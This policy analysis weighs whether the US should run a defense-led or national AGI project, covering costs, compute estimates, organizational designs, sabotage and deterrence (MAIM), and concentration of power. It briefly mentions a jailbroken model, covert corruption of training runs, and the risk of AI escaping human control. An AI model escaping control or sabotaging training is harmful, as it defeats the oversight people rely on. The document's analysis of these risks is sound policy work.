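Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. The requirement also covers subcontractors, so a lab couldn't avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

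The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a pattern of conduct. A lab that turned down one contract term probably wouldn't qualify, but one that refused the same term in every negotiation might. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements and advises suppliers to watch for them.

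Trump promised less than Anthropic had asked for on its two limits. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not cover the lawful surveillance that worried Amodei. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, with yearly reviews afterward. The government would therefore still set both limits and could change them without asking a supplier.

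Ending a contract hurts a lab only as much as the contract was worth, so this part of the memorandum gives the government little new power over companies that sell mostly to businesses and consumers. The part on purchasing may matter more. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. If that works, the Pentagon could drop a lab that refuses a contract term without having to label the lab a security risk.

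## What would a defense-led AGI project cost, and who has proposed one?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a crash program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The commission did not say what the program would cost, and Congress has not started one. For comparison, the United States spent about 0.8 percent of its national output on space at the peak of the Apollo program. The same share of today's economy would be $264 billion a year, a little over a third of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest in 2026.

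### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission can only advise. The first key recommendation in its yearly report, sent to Congress on November 19, 2024, was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The Manhattan Project was the secret, Army-run wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

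USCC's *Recommendations* asks Congress for two actions. One is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding to go with it, for deals with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Suppose a cloud company needs five years of rent to recover the price of a data center. An agency whose funding lasts two years can't promise that much. With multiyear authority, the agency could sign for five years, and it would typically owe a cancellation fee if Congress later stopped funding the contract.

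The other action is to have the defense secretary give AI-related items a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. If Nvidia were short of chips, the AGI project would get them first, even if Meta had ordered a year earlier.

A DX rating costs the Treasury almost nothing because the burden falls on the companies whose orders are delayed. It also reaches well beyond chips. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter article on the proposal, says the rating could cover firms that collect training data and every industrial transformer the project needed. The article calls this close to command-and-control power over the economy. It also says the proposal could cost the government hundreds of billions of dollars, and criticizes the commission for barely explaining its top recommendation.

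The commission's definition of AGI is also inconsistent. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI as good as a typical accountant, lawyer and chemist would meet the first standard and fail the second. The Manhattan Project had a clear test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded. Managers of an AGI program would need to know which standard they were paying for.

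Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He described the Manhattan Project and Apollo as contracts with industry too. The proposal is less military than its name suggests, since its only role for the Pentagon is assigning the priority rating, and another department could run the rest.

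The commission's later reports have other top priorities. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The 2026 report has 30 recommendations, ten of which the commission marked as most important, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). It focuses on AI, chips and data security, and the technology chapters in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover what China is doing with data and AI. The idea still has a supporter in Kuiken, who is now the commission's vice chair.

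### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted a government project a few months before the commission proposed one. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the mood in Washington would turn somber "somewhere around 26/27", as officials realized that AI would decide wars. They would ask whether the country needed "an AGI Manhattan Project". He expected the leading labs to merge into it "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

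He predicted that this would happen whether or not anyone liked it. Some of it looks less strange than it did in 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act shows that a "voluntary" merger might be coerced. But Congress has appropriated nothing close to trillions, and the labs remain separate companies, one of which has just sold shares to the public. Aschenbrenner's window for the project to begin runs into 2028, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong.

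### Newer proposals

Most proposals since then make a different main argument from the commission's. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, starts with espionage. It asserts that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or access inside them. It then discusses who might own and fund a state-backed project and how to secure it. If the main problem is theft, the government could spend its money on guards, background checks and secure buildings, which cost far less than chips.

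*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses the same point, citing a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model. The paper considers which safety measures the government could build in if it had already centralized development.

Other writers have used the Manhattan Project as a model for something narrower than AGI. *AI-for-Science*, from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a national platform that would apply AI to research in many fields, including chemistry and physics. It compares the platform to the Manhattan Project, but the platform could succeed without AGI.

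Calls for public control have also come from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it can't be left to "oligarchs". Both he and the commission would give the state a large role in frontier AI, but he wants to take power away from the companies, while the commission wanted to pay them to go faster.

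President Trump suggested an "AI Force" in a September 2026 social media post in which he promised to "cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*). When the White House announced an accord with AI companies about a week later, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An administration with that preference seems unlikely to force the labs to merge, although it was willing to threaten Anthropic.

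### What already exists

None of the three existing bodies that resemble the start of an AGI project has the money for a frontier model. Figures in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, allow a rough estimate of the cost of training one. The largest known model in mid-2025 was xAI's Grok 3. At the prices in the analysis, training a model of that size in 100 days would occupy about $5 billion worth of chips. If the chips last four years, 100 days of their working life costs about $360 million. Electricity, salaries, experiments and failed attempts would add to that, and the best models of late 2026 have probably needed more than Grok 3.

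The Pentagon's AGI committee has no money for a defense-led AGI project. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act required the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, in a database of AI laws, the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described it as a panel of senior defense officials.

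The committee analyzes where AI is heading and what adversaries are building. It also helps set Pentagon policy on how to test and govern advanced AI, a role that Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI single out. The original Senate bill called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and made the deputy defense secretary one of its two chairs, according to CongressDocket. Congress changed the name but kept AGI in the committee's remit without defining the term, as Lawfare noted. The committee's January report could be the Pentagon's first detailed public statement on AGI, if the Pentagon publishes it.

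The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy group that considers AGI a supreme national interest, says the mission links 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data into one research platform. The society complains that the mission has no way to draw in the private companies that build the largest models.

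An executive order can't appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the Energy Department. The department's best-known machines, Frontier and El Capitan, are too small to train a frontier model. Even if a $600 million machine like these were as efficient as the chips in Berg and Ho's calculation, it would need more than two years to train a model the size of Grok 3. To train a frontier model, the mission would need new appropriations or the use of companies' machines.

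On November 18, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Despite its name, the office distributes AI that companies have already built. The announcement, which Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted, describes the office's task as "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale", and the programs it mentions are the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. It includes a new logo and web address but no new money.

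The name comes from a September order in which Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that go beyond AGI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, writes that the change does not mark a technical milestone. An unnamed source told her that several senior posts in the office were empty, and the Pentagon would not confirm who was running Maven.

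The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a forecasting question titled *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*. To count, a single project must put $10 billion into a new lab, nationalize a large one or force several to merge. Small grants to many labs don't count. None of the three bodies meets these criteria. The Pentagon's only visible plan for training large models is the "strategic training core" in its unfunded request for data centers.

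### Manhattan and Apollo money in today's economy

Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak yearly cost at 0.4 percent of national output. Their Apollo figure, 0.8 percent, is for NASA's whole budget in its peak year, so it somewhat overstates the moon program's cost. The table applies these shares to an economy of about $33 trillion.

| Sum | Amount | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
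| Pentagon request for AI data centers, spread over several years | $46 billion | 0.14% |
| Pentagon request for AI and joint command and control, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | 0.18% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $132 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | $264 billion | 0.8% |
| Four hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2026 | $730 billion | 2.2% |
| Aschenbrenner's cluster, total | $1,000 billion | 3.0% |
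| Pentagon's whole budget, fiscal 2026 | $1,009 billion | 3.1% |

As a share of national output, the four hyperscalers are spending about five and a half times what the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, and almost three times what Apollo did. Even if only half of their spending is for AI, that half comes to 1.1 percent of national output, which is still more than Apollo. Some of the money goes abroad, so the burden on the American economy is a little lower than these shares suggest.

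A Manhattan-sized year of spending would take 13 percent of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget, and an Apollo-sized year would take 26 percent. The Pentagon's whole $46 billion request, which covers several years, is about a third of one Manhattan-sized year. Trump's stalled $350 billion reconciliation request could pay for one Apollo-sized year but would leave only $86 billion for everything else in it, including munitions and missile defense.

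An AGI project that matched Apollo's share of the economy also wouldn't have the same effect, because it would compete with companies that are already buying every advanced chip they can get. NASA had no such competition, since nobody else was paying to send people to the moon. At Epoch AI's prices, about $180 billion of the project's annual budget would go to computing hardware. If manufacturers couldn't expand quickly, much of that money would raise prices or move chips from companies to the government, and the country would gain less computing power than the spending implies.

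Aschenbrenner imagined a single trillion-dollar cluster working on one goal. Spending that much on any technology would have seemed far-fetched in 2024, but the four hyperscalers may together spend a trillion dollars in 2027. That would pay for about 23 gigawatts of data centers, though the companies will spread the money over many sites and use much of the capacity to serve customers.

### How large a model could a national project train?

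Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3. They were estimating what a project could physically do with enough money and political support, not recommending or predicting one.

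They reached the figure in two ways. The simpler one starts with spending at Apollo's peak, which they put at $244 billion a year because they assumed a slightly smaller economy. It makes these assumptions:

- The project spends at that rate for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware.
- A dollar of hardware performs 22 billion operations a second at first, and 30 percent more each year.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed.
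- Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The other method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes the project takes over most of the AI chips in the United States. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure lies between the two results.

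Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho didn't expect the power demand to stop the project, because power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. They worried more about time, since developers normally work up to a new scale through smaller experiments that have to happen one after another. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could also cut off the chip supply just when the government most wanted a project.

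Private spending in 2026 has passed the level assumed in the estimate. Three years at $244 billion a year is $732 billion, almost exactly what the four hyperscalers expect to spend this year alone. The Nvidia method assumed that hardware would cost an average of $230 billion a year for the whole country. If half of the four companies' capital expenditure is for AI, and the usual two-thirds of that goes to hardware, they alone are spending about $250 billion on AI hardware this year.

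The schedule is also out of date because nobody has started the project. Berg and Ho imagined it taking 30 months, from July 2025 to the end of 2027, and thought it would reach its goal about two years ahead of the normal trend. If Congress began in January 2027 and the work took as long, it would finish in mid-2029, only about six months before the trend would reach the same goal. The companies' spending has probably made that later date earlier, in which case the lead could disappear.

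The power assumption still matters a lot, because the training run needs its electricity in one place. The largest AI data center in May 2026 cost $35 billion, which pays for about 0.8 gigawatts. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, a single site will reach 7.4 gigawatts around the start of 2029. A government project might beat that by taking over nearby power plants, as Berg and Ho suggest, though the people who rely on those plants would object.

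By late 2026, the main thing a national project could add is pooled computing power, which private companies can't easily do themselves. They divide the country's chips among themselves and use many of them to answer customers' questions. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the computing under one organization would give it four to five times as much as the largest single project, without any extra chips.

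By the same arithmetic, if the Pentagon acted alone, about $31 billion of its $46 billion would go to hardware. At the prices Berg and Ho expected for 2027, that would buy enough chips to complete a training run of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. This is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and a twenty-fifth of what the national project would use. The Pentagon would have to link all its planned sites into one system and suspend all other military use of them until the run was done.

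### Four ways to organize a project

"A Manhattan Project for AI" can mean at least four arrangements, and they need very different things from the government.

| Design | Money | Chips | Staff | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | All costs, including $44 billion per gigawatt | New purchases | New researchers | Appropriations and special pay rules |
| Merger of private labs under state direction | Compensation for owners, then running costs | The labs' own and rented machines | The labs' researchers, if they stay | Probably a new law |
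| Large contract with one or more firms | A share of the firms' costs | The firms' machines, with priority for new ones | The firms' researchers, with clearances | Multiyear contracting and a DX rating |
| Government computing lent to firms | Data centers and power | New purchases | Operators and security staff | Appropriations and rules for private use |

A government laboratory could afford salaries more easily than chips. Hiring 300 researchers at $2 million each would cost $600 million a year, just over 1 percent of OpenAI's computing budget. Federal pay rules don't normally allow such salaries, though a laboratory run by a contractor, as many of the Energy Department's are, could pay more freely. The laboratory would also have to persuade researchers to take the job, and the Pentagon has trouble filling much less unusual posts. The office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled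 three of ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

A merger is the only design that pools the labs' machines quickly, so it comes closest to what Berg and Ho modeled, but it would be the hardest to carry out. The Constitution requires the government to pay owners for property it takes, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November by selling only some of its shares. A government that took over the company would also inherit about $895 billion of spending commitments. Google DeepMind shares machines with Alphabet's other businesses, and xAI is part of a rocket company, so a merger plan would have to specify which parts to include.

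The president probably couldn't order AI labs to merge on his own. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. Labs that merged by choice would need protection from antitrust law. Their researchers could still resign or protest, as Google employees did over Project Maven.

The commission and Kuiken favored a large contract. The firms already have chips and researchers, so the government could pay for part of the work and let private investors cover the rest. If it paid a fifth of a $50 billion yearly computing budget, it would spend $10 billion a year. That is fifty times the ceiling on each contract the Pentagon gave the labs in 2025, but less than a tenth of a year's spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The firm would keep its other customers and owners, and the government would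 have only the control it had negotiated.

Lending computing to firms would cost nearly as much as a government laboratory, since chips and buildings are most of the expense, but the government wouldn't have to recruit researchers. The national laboratories set a precedent by letting outside scientists apply for time on their supercomputers. In return for the computing, the government could ask firms to accept tighter security or safety tests.

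Whether a lab would agree depends on what the loan is worth. At Epoch AI's prices, one gigawatt of computing capacity costs roughly $9.5 billion a year to own and power, if the chips last four years and everything else lasts twenty. Lending it all to OpenAI would cover about a fifth of the company's 2026 computing budget. Splitting it evenly among four labs would save each about $2.4 billion a year, which a large lab could give up if it disliked the conditions.

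## Is a defense-led AGI project a good idea?

A defense-led AGI project is probably not a good idea. The strongest arguments for one are that foreign spies could steal a private lab's models and that elected officials should control a technology that could decide wars. Both are better reasons to guard and regulate the labs than to replace them. A project could also provoke China, and it would give a few officials enormous power. The gap between military and private spending affects whether the government could build AGI by itself but has little bearing on whether the government should control AGI.

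### Four arguments for a project

Some people argue that the government should take over AGI development to prevent theft. They reason that a rival who steals a model gets most of the benefit of developing it for almost nothing, and that the government can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service but private labs can't. *America's Superintelligence Project* also warns of sabotage and concludes that the stakes are too high to leave things as they are.

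The best reply to the argument from theft, made in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is that the government could provide or require strong security at labs it doesn't own. If this cost $2 billion a year at each of five labs, the $10 billion total would be 1.4 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026. A state project could also leak. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the Soviet Union got key information out of the original Manhattan Project. It adds that isolating the computers and watching the staff closely could put off the best researchers. The argument from theft still works if the country has enough skilled security people to protect one lab but not five.

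The argument from accountability is that AGI could decide wars, and decisions that important should be made by people voters can remove. Nobody votes for the head of an AI company, so on this argument elected officials should control AGI.

But a government can control something it neither owns nor builds. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't make airliners, but it decides which ones may carry passengers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the government can already act against an AI lab within hours. He claims that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after officials learned that someone had jailbroken it, or tricked it into ignoring its safety rules, and that the company was under export controls two hours later (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The government has since lifted those controls.

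Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, and manages federal relations with the labs, so he has a reason to make the government's powers sound effective. If his account is right, labs are more exposed to export controls than past practice suggested. But an official who can act in two hours without asking Congress or a court is not very accountable either.

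Some people accept the accountability argument without wanting the military in charge. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the labs, but in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) he also objects that the industry is "embedding itself within the Security State", so he presumably would not want the Pentagon to run it. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes national laboratories under democratic control, but only if the two companies fail financially. Anthropic is unlikely to fail soon, given its $81 billion stock offering in November.

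The safety argument is that competing labs have a reason to skimp on safety work. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so its managers could stop when a model looked dangerous without losing to another American lab. Fewer developers would also mean fewer chances of a disaster. If five labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of building an AGI they couldn't control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 percent.

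The chances aren't really independent, because labs use similar methods and would probably share a flaw. A single project would still be competing with China, and Forethought notes that a government that had justified the project as a way to win might find it politically hard to pause. In May 2026 President Trump canceled the signing of an order on advanced AI because he disliked the draft. He told reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). Any president who ran an AGI project would have the same political interest in staying ahead.

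Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves. He has an obvious interest in persuading people that labs can restrain themselves, and his commitment won't really be tested until pausing would mean losing OpenAI's competitive position.

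Only the state can order companies to pool their chips and power. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give one project four to five times as much computing power as the largest existing one. If AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, that gain equals about 15 months of growth. A merger that delayed the companies' construction by more than that would cancel the gain. Pooling would also take chips away from the businesses that now rent them.

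### Would a project provoke China?

Many supporters of a project believe that superintelligence, AI well beyond AGI, would let one country dominate the rest. If they are right, a rival couldn't afford to wait for the United States to finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it. They expect sabotage to escalate in steps:

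- spying on a lab's staff and messages
- secretly corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs badly
- openly hacking a data center's cooling or power supply
- bombing data centers or power plants
- threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI

The United States couldn't easily protect a project against this. Satellites could see a compound in the desert. Burying the data center would take three to five times as long as a normal build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a large fraction of the project's top researchers to be Chinese nationals, which would make it hard to both hire the best people and keep spies out.

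The problem with this argument is that China would have much the same reason to sabotage a private lab close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that companies are financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Keeping development private therefore doesn't remove the risk of sabotage, though a military project that openly aimed at dominance would be a clearer threat than a company selling chatbots.

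MAIM also depends on each side noticing in time that the other is close, and satellites can't detect algorithmic improvements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers readers to critics of MAIM, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out what would have to change for it to work as deterrence. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

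*Superintelligence Strategy* would leave private AI companies in business, and Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks, who wrote it, all had ties to such companies. Schmidt used to run Google. When the paper came out, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data services to AI labs and the Pentagon, and Hendrycks had advised both Scale AI and xAI.

Katzke and Futerman reason in a similar way but reach a more hopeful conclusion. For the sake of argument, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Racing then risks war, loss of control over the AI and the end of democracy at home, so both countries should prefer that neither builds it. They illustrate the choice with these payoffs, where a higher number is better:

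| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

The United States does better by racing if China races (1 instead of 0) and by holding back if China holds back (10 instead of 2). If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then on average holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than 1/9.

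The result depends heavily on these numbers, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would have to be more than 50 percent sure that China would not race before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, both countries would race regardless of what they expected the other to do, even though both would be better off if neither did. People who expect the United States to win the race and keep control of the resulting AGI are in effect assuming that racing alone is worth more than 10.

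Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would rationally build superintelligence. In this case, it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would make holding back the rational choice.

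Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful in 2026, because companies use the same data centers to train frontier models and to serve ordinary customers. An agreement that covered only government projects would also miss most of the relevant machines. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Inspection is a good example of the difference, since uranium enrichment plants don't also provide unrelated consumer services.

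### What would a project do at home?

A technology that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat domestic opponents. A defense-led project would give the president and a small number of officials control of it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that this concentrated control would make a successful coup far more likely.

Supporters can reply that companies might concentrate just as much power in people nobody elected. In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The reply is convincing if the alternative to a state project is one dominant company. It is weaker if the alternative is several labs, because they can compete with each other. They can also say no to the government, as Anthropic did, whereas the managers of a military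 project would have far less room to refuse.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find, because outside researchers notice flaws that developers miss, and a classified project would shut most of those researchers out. The government could give some of them security clearances, but these take an average of 243 days. Schneier on Security notes that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so a reviewer who applied when a model was finished might start work after its replacement had come out. The government could avoid this delay by clearing a permanent group of reviewers in advance, but it would then be choosing its own critics.

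Some researchers would refuse to join a defense-led project, as the protests at Google over Project Maven suggest. Others might be glad to leave a company they distrust, especially if the project offered them more computing power. Their decisions would probably depend on who was in charge, since a civilian agency might attract people who would never work for the Pentagon.

Opponents also argue that government money would add little, since the four hyperscalers already spend almost three times as much per year as an Apollo-scale program would. This argument is strong while private AI investment is booming. If investors lost faith in AI, the government could buy idle data centers cheaply, and its money would add much more.

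### One Western project or several?

Forethought, a research group, weighed many of these points together by comparing one centralized Western project with several:

| Question | In favor of one project | Against one project |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western labs | No domestic competitors | Regulation could restrain several labs, and competition can also reward safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause | China might centralize too, and bureaucracy could slow the United States |
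| Concentration of power | Careful design could include checks and balances | Fewer independent centers of power, and less access to advanced AI for everyone else |
| Theft | Fewer systems to protect, with more resources | A bigger prize would attract earlier and more serious attacks |

Forethought could not tell whether a single AGI project would increase or reduce racing with China and theft. It expected a single project to reduce racing among Western labs, though perhaps not by much, and to concentrate power. Competing labs have to sell access to their models to survive, while a single project would share its models only as long as its managers or the government chose to.

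The paper offered a very uncertain best guess that a single project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. Its firmest conclusion was that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

Forethought also explained how it could be wrong. Regulators may fail to restrain competing labs. The government may be able to secure one project but not several. China may lack the chips to speed up in response. The danger of AI escaping human control could also outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Forethought doubted this, but its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals was below 10 percent, which it said was lower than many people's.

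Since Forethought published its analysis in December 2024, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has made the worry about concentrated power more convincing. But American policy toward the labs still relies heavily on voluntary cooperation, so Forethought's expectation that regulation could restrain them looks more optimistic than it did.

Some supporters of a single project think it is inevitable because training costs keep rising. Forethought replied that two projects can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If training cost $100 billion and the market were worth $250 billion, two developers could split it and each have $25 billion left. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* is less certain, saying that each government's decision on nationalization depends on how it perceives the risks and on whether AI advances suddenly.

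Forethought considered the quality of the arrangement more important than the number of projects. A central project could train and test the base models, then share models nearly as capable as its own with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several labs could continue developing models, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one.

### Which arguments depend on the spending gap?

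One way to find out is to imagine that the Pentagon could outspend every technology company.

| Argument | Would it change? |
|---|---|
| Private labs can't prevent theft | No |
| Elected officials should control AGI | No |
| One project could pause safely | Only partly, because private labs could continue |
| The state can pool chips and power | Yes, because the Pentagon could buy its own |
| A project would provoke China | Hardly |
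| A project would concentrate power | No, though the danger would be greater |
| Secrecy would hide mistakes | No |
| Researchers would refuse to join | Partly, because money can raise pay but can't remove moral objections |
| Government money would add little | Yes, this argument would disappear |

The safety argument depends more on legal authority than on money. With its current budget, the Pentagon could at most add another competitor to a race against richer private labs. To end the race at home, the government would need the legal authority to stop or merge the other labs, even if it had a larger budget.

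The spending gap is a good reason to doubt that the Pentagon could build AGI alone, but it doesn't justify leaving AGI to the companies. By that logic, any industry could escape regulation by outspending its regulator.

### Alternatives to a project

Security standards for private labs would address theft directly. In *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), Michael holds the companies responsible for protecting their models, which also keeps the cost out of the Pentagon's budget. Standards might not stop a determined foreign state. If the government seriously tried to secure several labs and failed, the case for moving the work to one site would be much stronger.

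Regulation could require every lab to pass the same safety tests, so that none lost customers by waiting. Trump has mostly chosen cooperation instead. His June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

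Michael is suspicious of labs that ask for rules. In Stan's account, Michael describes companies that want the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals don't get there first. Labs do benefit from rules that hold back competitors, but a lab that believes its own work is dangerous, and would lose its business if it stopped alone, has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Michael also has an interest, since fixed rules would leave officials like him less discretion.

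Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies should give the US government a 5 percent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). That would give the public a share of the profits but very little control. It might also make harsher measures less likely. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that in February Altman acknowledged sensing the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions people asked him online.

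An international project could end the race among its members. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, but *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to continue. Such a project would reassure China only if China joined, because Beijing would probably see a project limited to American allies as an American one. But if China joined, both countries would have to share the technology they most want to keep from each other.

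A ban or pause would avoid the question of who should build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and no country could verify that its rivals had stopped. Yet they expect MAIM to postpone superintelligence, which makes it something like a pause that countries enforce by sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

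Whether governments stop developing superintelligence will depend on how dangerous they believe it to be. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The 10 percent chance of losing control in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times as high. A government that believed that figure would have a strong reason to stop, provided it could check that its rivals had stopped too.
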